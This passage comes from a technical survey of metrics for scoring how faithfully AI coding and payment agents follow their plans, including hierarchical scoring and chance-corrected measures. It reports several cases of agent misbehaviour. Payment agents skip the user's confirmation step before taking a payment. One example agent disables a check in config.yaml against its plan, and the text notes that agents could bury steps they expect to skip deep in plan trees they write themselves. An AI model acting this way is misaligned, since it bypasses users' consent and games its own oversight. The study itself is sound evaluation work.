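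Scoring a plan at two levels of detail would take less work with hierarchical plans, since the agent has already written both levels. Oota and colleagues plan to release their plans and traces, so other researchers could score both levels without running the agents again. People would still need to check a sample of the matches, particularly for the broad subgoals, where it is hardest to decide whether an action matches the plan.

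## Correcting the score for the plan's detail

Nobody can say how many points a plan's level of detail adds to or subtracts from its score until somebody runs that experiment. Until then, an evaluator who wants comparable scores has to build a correction for detail into the formula. The date-parser run is a fair test of whether a correction works.

### Dividing by length or by the worst case

A longer plan gives an agent more steps to miss, so raw mismatch counts aren't comparable across plans. The alignment score corrects for this by dividing by the worst case, which puts every plan on a scale from 0 to 1. But under the permissive rule the coarse plan still scores highest, at 1.00 against 0.88 and 0.82 for the others, because dividing doesn't change which calls count as matching the plan.

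One could also divide the score by the highest value that the plan's length allows. Under one-to-one matching, with a plan shorter than the trace, this gives:

[2L / (m + n)] ÷ [2m / (m + n)] = L / m

The corrected score measures step coverage, with steps counted in order. It raises the three plans' scores from 0.29, 0.59 and 0.73 to 1, 1 and 0.8, so it favors coarse plans instead of penalizing them. The edit to config.yaml also no longer affects the score.

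*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) applies a formula of this kind to 2,646 real coding sessions. It sorts plan steps and tool calls into six types, such as reading, writing and executing, and defines divergence as 1 − L/m, where L is the length of the longest sequence of types that the plan and the trace share in order. If each step gets one type, the date-parser run has a divergence of 0 from the coarse and middle plans and 0.1 from the detailed one. The agent skipped two of the detailed plan's steps, but only one raises the divergence, because opening config.yaml counts as reading and so matches the planned step of viewing the diff.

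Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data also show how much a fidelity score depends on which plan the evaluator uses as the denominator. In 535 sessions, the agent wrote both a formal task list and plans in ordinary prose. Agreement between the two was poor, averaging 0.275 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agents typically wrote the task list early, dividing the work as the user's request did, and wrote the prose later, listing the next few steps in the code. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich pool the two, which avoids choosing between them but mixes two levels of detail in one denominator.

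The equivalent correction for the all-or-nothing score is to take the m-th root of the share of runs with full marks, which gives a rate per step, as in the previous section. This works for a group of runs but not for a single run, because its score is 0 or 1 and taking a root leaves either unchanged.

Length corrections fail because a plan's length is a poor indicator of what it permits. The plan "Understand the problem, look around, do what is needed, make sure it works, finish" has five steps, like the middle plan, so it gets the same correction. But it permits the edit to config.yaml and almost any other action.

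### Pairing recall with precision

Process miners handle permissive models by reporting precision beside recall. Precision is the share of permitted behaviour that actually occurred:

precision = observed traces that the plan permits / all traces that the plan permits

A plan that permits everything scores close to 0. But Syring and colleagues point out that the fraction used for this score is undefined when a model permits infinitely many traces, as the plan "find the fault" does.

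Several measures estimate precision without counting all the permitted traces. One replays the observed traces and compares, at each point, the next activities the model allows with those that occurred. Process miners call the unused options escaping edges. Another searches for an anti-alignment, a permitted trace as different as possible from the observed ones, and lowers precision as the difference grows. A limit on the trace's length keeps the search finite. A third compares how fast the number of possible traces grows with length, a rate that exists even for an infinite set and is calculated from the eigenvalues of a matrix describing the model.

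These estimates aren't equally reliable. Removing behaviour that the model permits but that never occurred should not lower precision, yet it can lower the escaping-edges score. Anti-alignments avoid this problem, but their score can fall when a trace that fits the model is added, which shouldn't happen either. The eigenvalue measure has neither problem.

Escaping edges are the easiest to work out by hand. Suppose the agent could make any of 16 calls at each point in the date-parser run. The coarse plan rules none of them out. Suppose the middle plan leaves 4 options at each of the ten calls it covers, and the detailed plan leaves 2. If the evaluator sets aside the uncovered calls, precision is 1/16, 1/4 and 1/2. Taking call coverage as recall, one can combine the two with the harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

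| | Coarse | Middle | Detailed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Precision | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

The coarse plan drops from first to last. But precision counts every unused option as excess, including options a sensible plan should leave open. The step "If the test fails, edit and run it again" loses precision whenever the first edit works. A plan that listed the agent's twelve calls exactly, including the edit to config.yaml, would score 1 on both recall and precision. Process miners call this overfitting, and it is worse for agents because an evaluator often has only one trace per plan, while a company's log may contain thousands of traces.

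### Recall and precision in payment agents

Huang, Chua and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, use a related pair of measures for a payment system in which several agents hand work to one another. They compare transitions, meaning pairs of consecutive agents, with those in the expected workflow:

transition recall = expected transitions that occurred / all expected transitions

transition precision = expected transitions that occurred / all transitions that occurred

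Their Agentic Success Rate is the harmonic mean of the two. They tested 18 models on 1,000 requests, divided equally among registering a card, retrieving a card, making a payment and rejecting irrelevant requests. Each model ran every request five times, for a total of 90,000 runs.

A payment should involve ten transitions, including a detour to get the user's explicit confirmation. Some runs skipped the detour and made only eight of the ten, with no unexpected transitions. These runs therefore had a transition recall of 80%, a transition precision of 100% and a combined score of 88.9%. Ten of the 18 models skipped the detour at least once, including GPT-4.1, even though it scored 100% on both task success and an older measure that ignores the order of handoffs.

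Huang and colleagues describe the ten models as skipping the confirmation "systematically", but some of them rarely did. GPT-4.1 averaged 99.96% on payments. Each skipped confirmation lowers a run's score by 11.1 points, so that average corresponds to only four or five such runs out of 1,250. Qwen2.5-32B's average of 99.99% corresponds to about one. Readers who saw only the average would be unlikely to guess that the system had sometimes taken a payment without asking, so the skipped transition is more useful to know than the score.

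Despite its name, transition precision doesn't measure how much a plan permits. It is call coverage applied to transitions, just as transition recall is step coverage applied to transitions. This causes no trouble in the payment system, where the designers wrote one expected sequence in the same units as the log. With plans at different levels of detail, the combined score depends on how the evaluator treats consecutive calls that belong to the same step. For the date-parser run, with the coarse plan read generously, it would be:

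| Treatment of consecutive calls for one step | Coarse | Middle | Detailed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep every call | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Merge them into one | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The coarse plan has a single transition, from finding the fault to fixing it. This is one of 11 transitions in the trace if the evaluator keeps every call, but the only one if the evaluator merges the calls. The ranking reverses between these two methods, much as it did between one-to-one and permissive matching.

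### Subtracting a chance baseline

Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for chance agreement between two annotators, suggests another approach:

corrected score = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

For the two annotators of the ALFWorld runs, chance agreement works out at about 55%.

For fidelity, "chance" could be the plan's average score against traces from other tasks. A vague plan fits those traces too, so fitting its own adds nothing to its corrected score. Suppose the coarse, middle and detailed date-parser plans average 1.00, 0.70 and 0.40 against other bug-fixing runs. These baselines are invented, but the more detailed plans would plausibly score lower because few other runs would open dates.py. Subtracting the baselines from the permissive alignment scores leaves 0, 0.18 and 0.42. Kappa's formula gives 0.60 for the middle plan and 0.70 for the detailed one. For the coarse plan it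 gives 0/0, which an evaluator would have to define as 0.

This remains a proposal, since no published fidelity score appears to use such a baseline. The closest precedent comes from Oota and colleagues, who tested whether models choose a type of plan to suit the task. They shuffled each model's plan types among the tasks 5,000 times, keeping the overall mix the same. For every pairing of model and benchmark, the model's actual choices did no better than the shuffled ones, within expected random variation. Choices that looked task-specific were mostly a general habit. A fidelity baseline should detect the same lack of specificity in a vague plan.

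*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) used shuffled plans as a placebo and reports that agents given a real plan for retail tasks succeeded 7.2 percentage points more often than agents given a shuffled one (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4). *Plans Fade Fast* (2026), which compares a model's internal activity with and without a plan in its context, notes that shuffled plans and filler text of equal length are still needed to isolate the effect of a plan's content. Neither paper measures fidelity, but the retail experiment shows that comparing real plans with shuffled ones is practical.

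The result depends heavily on the comparison set. Even "find the fault" gets credit when compared with traces of flight bookings, because it distinguishes debugging from travel. The detailed plan might get little credit when compared with other runs of the date-parser task. Runs without a plan are an appealing comparison because they show what the agent would have done anyway. Liu and colleagues found that Devstral-small, without a plan, still navigated, reproduced, patched and validated in that order in most runs, with some other actions in between. Its raw compliance with a plan listing those four phases therefore overstates the plan's influence.

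But influence and fidelity are different, and *The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) shows how a no-plan baseline can mislead. In its tasks, an agent could usefully inspect either of two pieces of information first, A or B. The agent received a plan to start with A, an otherwise identical plan to start with B, or no plan. On retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna chose A in 90.9% of runs with the A plan, 84.9% with no plan and 0.3% with the B plan. Removing the A plan lowered the rate by only 6 percentage points, but replacing it with the B plan lowered it by about 91. The agent was highly responsive to plans, but removing the A plan had little effect because the agent usually chose A anyway.

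That habit also depended on the order in which a customer's records appeared. When Li and colleagues reversed the order in a second experiment, Luna's rate of choosing A on retail tasks without a plan fell from 96.7% to 0%. With the A plan, it chose A every time in both orders. Subtracting the no-plan rate would therefore credit the plan with 3.3 points in one order and 100 in the other, even though Luna's behaviour with the plan was the same.

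Kappa's formula gives 1 in both cases because it divides by the difference between 1 and the baseline, but this division also magnifies small lapses when the baseline is high. If the agent had followed the A plan in 95% of runs, its corrected score would have been about −0.5 with one order and 0.95 with the other.

A baseline can also discount the steps that users care about most. Suppose a plan includes backing up a database, and nearly every run in the comparison set does too. Following that step then adds almost nothing to the agent's score, even though the backup was important to the user who approved the plan.

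Li and colleagues' results suggest that runs under a different plan would be a better comparison. In the experiment that reversed the records, switching priorities changed the choice by 96.7 to 100 points in every group, whichever order the agent saw. A vague plan would still get no credit, since runs under other plans would satisfy it too, while a plan that matched the agent's habits could get full credit. However, the evaluator would have to run the agent again and write a reasonable alternative plan for every task.

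### Counting the bits a plan saves

An evaluator can ask how much the plan helps someone describe this trace, instead of comparing the plan with other traces. In information theory, describing an event with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. An event with a probability of 0.8 takes 0.32 bits, and one with a probability of 1/16 takes 4.

*An Entropic Relevance Measure for Stochastic Conformance Checking in Process Mining* (Polyvyanyy, Moffat and García-Bañuelos, 2020) scores process models by entropic relevance, the average number of bits needed to describe a trace with the model's help. Lower is better. A trace that the model permits takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives it. Any other trace is encoded activity by activity in a background code, which takes more bits. The total also includes the selector cost, which is the number of bits needed to indicate which method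 applies to each trace. Permissive models do badly because they spread probability over many traces that never occur, leaving less for those that do.

*DIFF-ERO* (De Smedt, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A model allows two traces, each with a probability of 0.5, so each takes 1 bit to encode. A third trace of three events doesn't fit the model because it skips a required approval. With four possible activities and an end marker, encoding it event by event takes 4 × log₂ 5, or 9.29 bits. Adding it to the log raises the average from 1 bit per trace to 4.68, including the bits that record whether each trace fits the model.

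In the date-parser run, with 16 possible calls at each point, describing the 12 calls without a plan takes 12 × 4 = 48 bits. Assume again that the middle plan narrows each of its ten covered calls to 4 equally likely options (2 bits) and the detailed plan to 2 options (1 bit). The two config.yaml calls still cost 4 bits each, and marking which two of the 12 calls fall outside the plan costs another 7.8 bits:

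| Bits | Coarse | Middle | Detailed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covered calls | 48 | 20 | 10 |
| Uncovered calls | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Marking the uncovered calls | 0 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Total | 48 | 35.8 | 25.8 |
| Saving | 0% | 25% | 46% |

The coarse plan saves no bits, which is accurate because the plan isn't useful. If a strict evaluator decides that it doesn't cover the config.yaml calls, the total rises to 55.8 bits, which is worse than the total with no plan.

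Unlike entropic relevance, this calculation marks individual calls. Polyvyanyy and colleagues mark whole traces, so a single call that doesn't fit means the entire trace is encoded with the background code. The two config.yaml calls would then remove all the savings from the middle and detailed plans. Marking whole traces may suit a log of thousands of them, but for one run it would be almost as coarse as the all-or-nothing score.

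The saving is much higher for detailed plans, and the skipped diff and linter steps don't lower it because it covers only what the agent did. An evaluator could also count the bits needed to mark which two of the ten planned steps never happened. This adds 7.2 bits and lowers the detailed plan's saving to 31%, which is still higher than the middle plan's. But skipping a redundant linter run adds as many bits as skipping a backup.

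The plan also takes bits to write down. If each of the detailed plan's ten steps takes 4 bits, the plan takes 40, more than the 22 it saves. Polyvyanyy and colleagues leave the model's size out of the score and plot it separately, noting that the model usually takes few bits to describe. This is reasonable when one model describes a large log, but agents often write a new plan for every run.

The percentages also depend on how many calls were possible. If there were 256 possible calls instead of 16, and the plans still narrowed them to 4 and 2, the middle plan's saving would be 54% instead of 25%. Polyvyanyy and colleagues report their measure in bits per trace and reject any attempt to put it on a scale from 0 to 1.

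Real calls aren't equally likely either. If an observer is already 90% sure the agent will run the test after an edit, a plan that mentions the test can save at most 0.15 bits. Using more realistic probabilities therefore brings back the default trap, because a plan gets little credit for steps the observer already expected.

### One corrected number or two

A saving in bits depends on how informative the plan is as well as how faithfully the agent follows it. Suppose one agent writes a plan as specific as the middle one and keeps to it for all 12 calls. Its trace takes 24 bits to encode, a saving of 50%. Another writes a plan as specific as the detailed one but breaks it once, to switch off a check in config.yaml. Its trace takes 20 bits, a saving of 58%. The agent that broke its plan ranks higher because its plan was more informative. This ranking would mislead someone choosing an agent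 that does what it says, just as an uncorrected score that favoured vagueness would.

Even when every component measures fidelity, a combined score can hide the fact that two agents need different fixes. Liu and colleagues take the geometric mean of three measures, and report all three beside it: the share of planned phases that appear, the share in the right order, and how free the run is of unplanned phases. In one test, they removed the reproduction phase from the plan. Among runs that failed to fix the bug, DeepSeek-V3 and Devstral-small both averaged 0.76 overall. But DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.66, 0.66 and 0.97 on the three measures, because it left out about a third of the plan and added almost nothing. Devstral-small followed most of the plan but added many unplanned phases, so it scored 0.90, 0.90 and 0.56.

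It therefore makes sense to report fidelity and informativeness separately. For the date-parser run, a report could look like this:

| | Coarse | Middle | Detailed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planned steps carried out | 2 of 2 | 5 of 5 | 8 of 10 |
| Calls covered | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Bits saved per covered call | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The bottom row shows that the coarse plan's perfect record gives no information about which calls the agent would make. This row also depends less on the agent's behavior than the total saving does, because it deducts nothing for departures from the plan.

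An evaluator can measure informativeness before the agent acts. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) describes how an agent can choose which of its planned actions to tell an observer, by calculating how much each would improve the observer's understanding of the agent's intentions. On average, the most informative actions were those that directly brought about part of the goal. In the date-parser plan, this finding would favour "edit dates.py" over "open dates.py". It also suggests that a short plan naming every intended change could be more useful to a reviewer than a long one listing every file to read.

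The best reason to use a single number is that a training algorithm needs one reward. Rewarding bits saved would remove the agent's incentive to write vague plans, but it would encourage the agent to fill plans with easily predicted calls. A developer could instead set a minimum level of informativeness and, for plans that meet it, reward only fidelity. The agent would then gain nothing from adding detail beyond the minimum, although the developer would still have to decide where to set it.

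## Scoring fidelity at several levels of a plan

The three plans for the date-parser task describe the same work at different levels of detail, so an evaluator can arrange them as one tree and score the run against all three together. The coarse steps go at the top, the middle steps below them, and the detailed steps at the bottom as leaves.

The whole plan has a weight of 1, and each step divides its weight equally among the steps directly below it:

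| Coarse step | Middle step | Detailed steps | Weight of each detailed step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find the fault (1/2) | Locate the function (1/4) | Search; open dates.py; open the test file | 1/12 |
| | Reproduce the failure (1/4) | Run the test | 1/4 |
| Fix it and check the fix (1/2) | Edit the function (1/6) | Edit dates.py | 1/6 |
| | Check the change (1/6) | Run the test; view the diff; run the linter; run the full suite | 1/24 |
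| | Submit (1/6) | Submit | 1/6 |

The score is the total weight of the leaves that the agent carried out. The agent skipped the diff and the linter, which together weigh 2/24, so it scores 1 − 2/24, or 0.92. An unweighted average over the ten leaves gives 0.80.

Suppose the plan had split "locate the function" into 30 small actions instead of three, and the agent had done them all. The flat average would rise to 35/37, or 0.95, although the agent still skipped the same two steps. The tree score would stay at 0.92, because the 30 actions would share the same weight of 1/4 that the three had shared. With hierarchical scoring, dividing a step more finely doesn't change the weight of anything outside it. Listing the actions within one step can therefore change the score by no more than that step's weight, which is 0.17 for "check the change".

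Scoring at several levels doesn't stop trivial steps from diluting other steps under the same parent. If "check the change" also contained 16 trivial checks that the agent completed, the diff and the linter would weigh 1/120 each and the score would be 0.98. Adding a trivial third step at the top level instead, such as "read the instructions", would raise the score to 0.94.

### Calls outside the plan

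The tree score is a weighted form of step coverage, so the edit to config.yaml doesn't affect it. To show such calls, an evaluator can report the finest level of the tree at which each call is still covered. Let a coarse or middle step cover any number of calls, but let a detailed step, which is a single action, cover only one. The date-parser run then divides as follows:

| Finest level that covers the call | Calls |
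| --- | --- |
| Detailed | 1 to 6, 11 and 12 |
| Middle | 7 and 8, the second edit and test run |
| Coarse | 9 and 10, opening and editing config.yaml |

The retries depart from the plan only in its details, while the config.yaml calls fit the plan only when it is stated as generally as "fix it and check the fix". A strict evaluator who rejects even that match would list the config.yaml calls as covered at no level. Either way, scoring at several levels separates them from the retries, which the alignment score could not do because it penalized all four calls equally.

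Another option is to add a requirement such as "change no file except dates.py" to the tree. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 web-research tasks, grades answers with trees that average 50 nodes and reach 603. It marks some nodes as critical and scores each parent as follows:

score = 0 if any critical child scores below 1

score = the average of the non-critical children if every critical child scores 1

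If all the children are critical and all pass, the parent scores 1. Adding the file requirement to the top of the date-parser tree as a non-critical step would lower the score to (1 + 0.83 + 0)/3, or 0.61. Making it critical would lower the score to 0.

*PPT-Eval* (2026) uses similar trees to grade agents that edit PowerPoint files, and it lists penalties for extraneous changes among its non-critical criteria. A user who approved a plan and then let the agent edit freely might well consider those criteria critical. As with AgentLTL's rules, the evaluator must think of each requirement before the run, whereas listing calls by level can expose a departure that nobody anticipated.

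### When a trace counts as carrying out a broad step

So far, the evaluator has had to judge whether a set of calls carries out "find the fault". Hierarchical task network planning, a branch of AI in which programs break broad tasks into smaller ones, has an exact definition. *Hierarchical Planning in the IPC* (2019) explains that it distinguishes actions, which an agent can execute directly, from abstract tasks, which it can't. Each abstract task has a set of methods, and each method lists smaller tasks that together achieve it. For the date-parser task, the methods might be:

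- fix the bug → find the fault, repair
- find the fault → search, open dates.py, open the test file, run the test
- repair → edit dates.py, run the test, repair
- repair → edit dates.py, run the test, run the full suite, submit

A trace follows an abstract task if it is a valid decomposition of that task. This means that starting with the task and repeatedly using the methods to replace abstract tasks, until only actions remain, can produce exactly that trace. If the methods leave the order of some tasks open, the trace can use any order they allow. The actions must also be executable in that order, which a completed run has already shown.

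Using each of the four methods once produces calls 1 to 8, 11 and 12. The second edit is valid because "repair" can contain another "repair". But the full trace is not a valid decomposition, because no method produces the config.yaml calls. *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence* (Lauer, Lin and Bercher, 2025) also describes a variant with task insertion, where only a subsequence of the actions has to be a valid decomposition. The run passes under that variant because the config.yaml calls can be treated as insertions. Extra calls don't lower the all-or-nothing score either.

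Once the methods for decomposing each task are specified, a plan's permitted traces follow from a definition rather than from anyone's judgment. Replacing a broad step with one of its decompositions never adds permitted traces, because it only selects one of the methods the original plan already allowed.

### Verifying a decomposition

Plan verification is the task of checking whether a given sequence of actions is a solution. Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015) proved in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* that it is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The problem remains NP-complete even if actions have no preconditions or effects, no method refers back to itself, and the tree is only two levels deep.

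The proof encodes vertex cover, the known hard problem of deciding whether a few points in a network can touch all its lines. Each line becomes a task that either of two actions can carry out, one for each end of the line. The difficulty therefore comes from deciding which task each action belongs to. Call 4 is a small example of this difficulty, since it could both locate the function and reproduce the failure.

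If every method lists its tasks in a fixed order, as the four date-parser methods do, verification takes only polynomial time. Such methods work like a context-free grammar, the kind programs use to parse computer code.

These results assume that every action is written out for every object it could apply to. Lauer and colleagues studied methods with variables, such as "edit *file*", for which verification is EXPTIME-complete even with a fixed order. If no method is empty, verification is PSPACE-complete, which researchers believe to be easier. An empty method lets an agent carry out a task by doing nothing, so it is the natural way to permit harmless omissions, such as not installing a library that is already installed.

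These worst cases probably matter little for a trace of a few dozen calls. The larger obstacle is that steps in ordinary language come without methods. Someone who writes "find the fault" doesn't list the ways of doing it, such as reading an error message, adding print statements or comparing the code with an older version. If the evaluator writes the methods and forgets one, verification will reject a good search that used it.

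A language model can supply a missing method. *ChatHTN* (2025) describes a planner that asks ChatGPT to break down a task when it has no method of its own. An evaluator could do the same, but the model's answer would determine which traces count as following the plan. If the evaluator asks the model after the run whether these calls are a reasonable way to find the fault, that is much the same as using a language model as judge.

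### Weighted trees in PaperBench

Researchers already use weighted trees to grade long tasks. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each paper has a tree of requirements, with 8,316 leaves across all 20 trees. A judge marks each leaf as passed or failed, and each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores.

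Two engineers drafted each tree, and one of the paper's original authors checked it. They set the weights by hand according to each requirement's importance relative to its siblings, regardless of difficulty. They kept dividing requirements until an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes. The level of detail therefore depended on what the grader needed, and Starace and colleagues add that a more reliable judge could work with coarser trees.

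Each paper's tree has between 69 and 1,963 leaves. If every leaf counted equally, the largest tree would make up 24% of the benchmark score and the smallest less than 1%. PaperBench instead averages the papers' scores, so each paper counts for 5%.

The largest tree also shows why weights matter within a paper. Of its 1,963 leaves, 1,815 concern whether experiments ran, 126 concern the code, and only 22 concern whether the results matched the paper's. With a flat average of the leaves, an agent could score 0.99 without reproducing any of the paper's results.

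People wrote the trees in PaperBench before the agents started, and the agents never saw them, so no agent could make its own tree easier, as it could with a plan it writes itself. Each tree and its accompanying notes took many tens of hours to write. Nobody will spend that long on an agent's plan for fixing a single bug, so evaluators will mostly have to use equal weights or ask a model to set them.

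### Scoring each part separately

Process miners can score each part of a process as well as the whole. In *Hierarchical Conformance Checking of Process Models Based on Event Logs*, Munoz-Gama, Carmona and van der Aalst cut a process model into parts with one entry and one exit each, and arrange the parts in a tree. For each part, they remove all other activities from the log, then compute precision and recall (which they call fitness).

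Scoring the parts of a plan separately can reveal a problem that doesn't show in the overall score. One test model had an overall fitness of 0.965 but contained a part with a fitness of 0.48.

The parts of a model can also score higher than the whole. Another model had an overall precision of about 0.34, while its 55 parts averaged 0.92. It allowed three subprocesses to run at the same time, but in the log they always ran one after another. Each subprocess was fine on its own, so the fault appeared only in the larger part that contained them. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment-Based Conformance Checking of Hierarchical Process Models*, scored a three-level model and got fitness values of 0.943, 0.960 and 0.960 for the levels, but 0.884 overall. They explain that scoring the levels separately ignores how activities on one level map to those on the next.

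An agent's plan can fail in the same way. Suppose the agent runs the date test, views the diff, runs the linter and runs the full suite, then makes one more edit and submits. A mapping that ignores order would count every leaf under "check the change" as carried out. But the agent has submitted code it never tested, so it hasn't checked the change.

PaperBench grades only the leaves, on the assumption that meeting all of a requirement's children also meets the requirement. Its trees could be written with that assumption in mind, but it isn't guaranteed to hold for an agent's plan. In *ChatHTN*, the planner adds a verifier task after the parts of each broad task. The verifier task changes nothing and is possible only if the broad task has had its intended effects. An evaluator could likewise test each parent separately, for example by checking whether the submitted version of dates.py had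 passed the full suite.

Such a test would also help evaluators recognize harmless variation. In the actual run, the agent carried out only two of the four leaves under "check the change". If the full suite runs the linter, as assumed earlier, an evaluator could reasonably conclude that the agent had checked its change to dates.py. When a parent passes but some of its children fail, the omissions were probably harmless. If the parent fails even though all its children pass, there is likely a fault in the plan or in the order of the work.

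### Weights and trees that fit the run

Using equal weights is also a judgment about how much each action matters. In the date-parser tree, equal weights make running the test before the edit count six times as much as running it afterwards. Few developers would choose that ratio, which arises only because "reproduce the failure" contains no other action.

Setting weights by hand doesn't remove the influence of the tree's shape. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight the objectives in a decision and found that they gave significantly more weight to parts of the tree that were set out in more detail. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* attributes this to people starting with equal weights at each branching and then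 adjusting them too little. If this applies to plans, an evaluator who sees four actions under "check the change" and one under "edit the function" may give checking extra weight for that reason alone. The plan's level of detail would then affect the score again, through the weights.

The shape of the tree matters even if the weights are always equal. Here are four ways to arrange the same ten leaves:

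| Arrangement | Score |
| --- | --- |
| "Check the change" as a third step at the top | 0.83 |
| The five middle steps at the top, with no coarse steps | 0.90 |
| The original tree | 0.92 |
| The diff and linter grouped two levels below "check the change" | 0.96 |

In the last arrangement, "check the change" is split into running the test and making final checks. The final checks are split into running the full suite and inspecting the code, and inspecting the code is split into the diff and the linter. Each further level would halve the penalty, but adding one requires another completed leaf to put beside the group. With eight completed leaves, someone who builds the tree after seeing the run can raise the score as high as 1 − 1/256, or 0.996, without changing any leaf.

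The obvious defence is to fix the tree before the run. Munoz-Gama and colleagues compute their tree from the structure of the process model alone, and each model has only one such tree, so nobody can fit it to the log. Plans in ordinary language lack the structure needed to compute a tree, but an agent can write one. Oota and colleagues, who scored hierarchical plans at their leaves, prompted the model on household tasks to label each subgoal as a single action or as one to decompose further. However, an agent can place the steps it is likely to skip deep in its own tree. If it fills in the lower levels during the run, it may also already know which steps will be difficult.

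Grouping the calls involves similar choices. Rebmann, Weidlich and van der Aa (2021), in *GECCO*, describe a log in which a clerk checks requests and a manager accepts or rejects them. A program that groups events by how closely they are related might merge them all into one activity, which would hide who did what. Their method lets the user set constraints first, such as never combining events from different roles. An evaluator of coding agents could rule that no step may combine edits to program code with edits to settings, unless the plan names both. The config.yaml edit would then appear as a separate step, even under the coarse plan.

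### Reporting a profile

Since any single score depends on the weights and the shape of the tree, an evaluator can leave the levels separate:

| Level | Steps carried out | Calls covered | Calls no longer covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coarse | 2 of 2 | 12 of 12 | None |
| Middle | 5 of 5 | 10 of 12 | Opening and editing config.yaml |
| Detailed | 8 of 10 | 8 of 12 | Second edit and test run |

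This profile needs no weights. It also resolves the apparent contradiction of a run that scores 1 against one plan and 0 against another, by showing that the agent carried out everything in the plan at the upper two levels and left out two actions at the lowest. A developer could compare two agents at the same level, so an agent with a more detailed plan would no longer be at a disadvantage. A reviewer can tell from the last column to check the settings change first, which none of the single scores made possible.

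Three levels is also a manageable number. When Munoz-Gama and colleagues asked seven people to divide six process models by hand, all seven people used a hierarchy, averaging 2.4 to 3.7 levels depending on the model. The algorithm produced five to eight levels for the same models.

A profile still depends on the mapping, and on whether the levels existed before the run. If an agent writes only "find the fault; fix it and check the fix", its profile has one level, and both scores at that level are perfect. An evaluator should leave the other levels blank, as for an agent that states no plan. If the evaluator wrote the missing levels, even before seeing the trace, the agent would lose marks for skipping steps it never said it would take.

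## Requiring every plan to be written at one fixed level

If every plan uses the same level of detail, evaluators don't have to fill in missing levels, and an agent can't raise its score by writing a vaguer plan. The most direct way to ensure this is to have someone other than the agent write the plan. Liu and colleagues did this with SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix bugs in real software projects. Its standard plan has four phases: navigate, reproduce, patch and validate.

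The analysis covered 21,120 runs by four models under eight settings. One setting used the standard plan and another used no plan. The other six each varied the standard plan by removing reproduction, removing validation, adding runs of the project's existing tests at the start and end, adding a summary of changes, moving patching ahead of reproduction, or repeating the plan every five steps. Most of the runs were attempts at the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified.

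### Three measures and their mean

Hand-written rules assign each tool call to a phase. If the plan has m phases, the measures are:

phase compliance = planned phases that appear in the run / m

order compliance = most planned phases whose first appearances follow the plan's order / m

phase fidelity = m / (m + unplanned phases that appear)

plan compliance = (phase compliance × order compliance × phase fidelity)^(1/3)

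Phase compliance is step coverage with phases as the steps. Phase fidelity resembles call coverage, but it counts kinds of activity instead of calls, so ten unplanned test runs lower it by the same amount as one.

In one of the printed runs, the agent spent four steps trying to reproduce the bug before it looked at the code, and it did not fix the bug. Reproduction first appears at step 1, navigation at step 5, patching at step 8 and validation at step 10. All four phases appear, so phase compliance is 1. Three of them (reproduction, patching and validation) first appear in the planned order, so order compliance is 3/4. If the run has no unplanned phases, plan compliance is the cube root of 0.75, or 0.91. In another run, which also failed to fix its bug, the agent navigated, patched and submitted. Its phase and order compliance are both 0.5, so its plan compliance is 0.63.

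With so few phases, a reader can sometimes infer what the agent did from an average score. When the plan put patching before reproduction, Devstral-small's successful runs averaged 0.75 for order compliance. A run that keeps to the old order scores exactly 0.75, and Liu and colleagues confirm that the model usually still reproduced the bug first.

### Compliance and success

Under the standard plan, runs that fixed the bug had about the same compliance as runs that didn't:

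| Model | Bugs fixed | Compliance, fixed | Compliance, not fixed | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.00001 |
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.285 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.032 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.60 |

The paper's summary, that following the plan helps all the agents, is stronger than these numbers support. Only two of the four differences are statistically significant, and the largest is 0.04. Even those two could partly reflect reverse causation, since an agent that gets stuck on a hard bug may never reach validation.

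GPT-5 mini is the exception because it adapted to the task. It often skipped reproducing easy bugs, whose reports tended to contain enough information to find the fault, and followed the plan more closely on harder ones. On the hardest bugs, its compliance was 0.83 when it succeeded and 0.68 when it failed.

The experiments that changed the plan are better evidence that plans matter. Removing the plan lowered every model's success rate, and repeating it every five steps raised success rates. Removing a single phase could do more harm than removing the whole plan. DeepSeek-R1's results are harder to compare because it wrote malformed tool calls in 349 runs without the reproduction phase and in 413 with the added summary. A run that ends early because of formatting errors can't reach validation, so its low compliance is weak evidence that the model disregarded the plan.

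A fixed plan can also make an agent fail to fix bugs it could otherwise fix. Without a plan, each model fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with one. Much of this was chance, and only 4 to 16 bugs per model remained after Liu and colleagues allowed for variation between repeated runs. In the cases they inspected, the agent had followed the instruction to reproduce the bug, written a faulty test, and then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test.

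### Agreement on the mapping

In a check of 320 actions, chance-corrected agreement on each action's phase was 0.99. It was 0.35 in the study by Oota and colleagues, where annotators judged whether ALFWorld runs had followed free-form plans.

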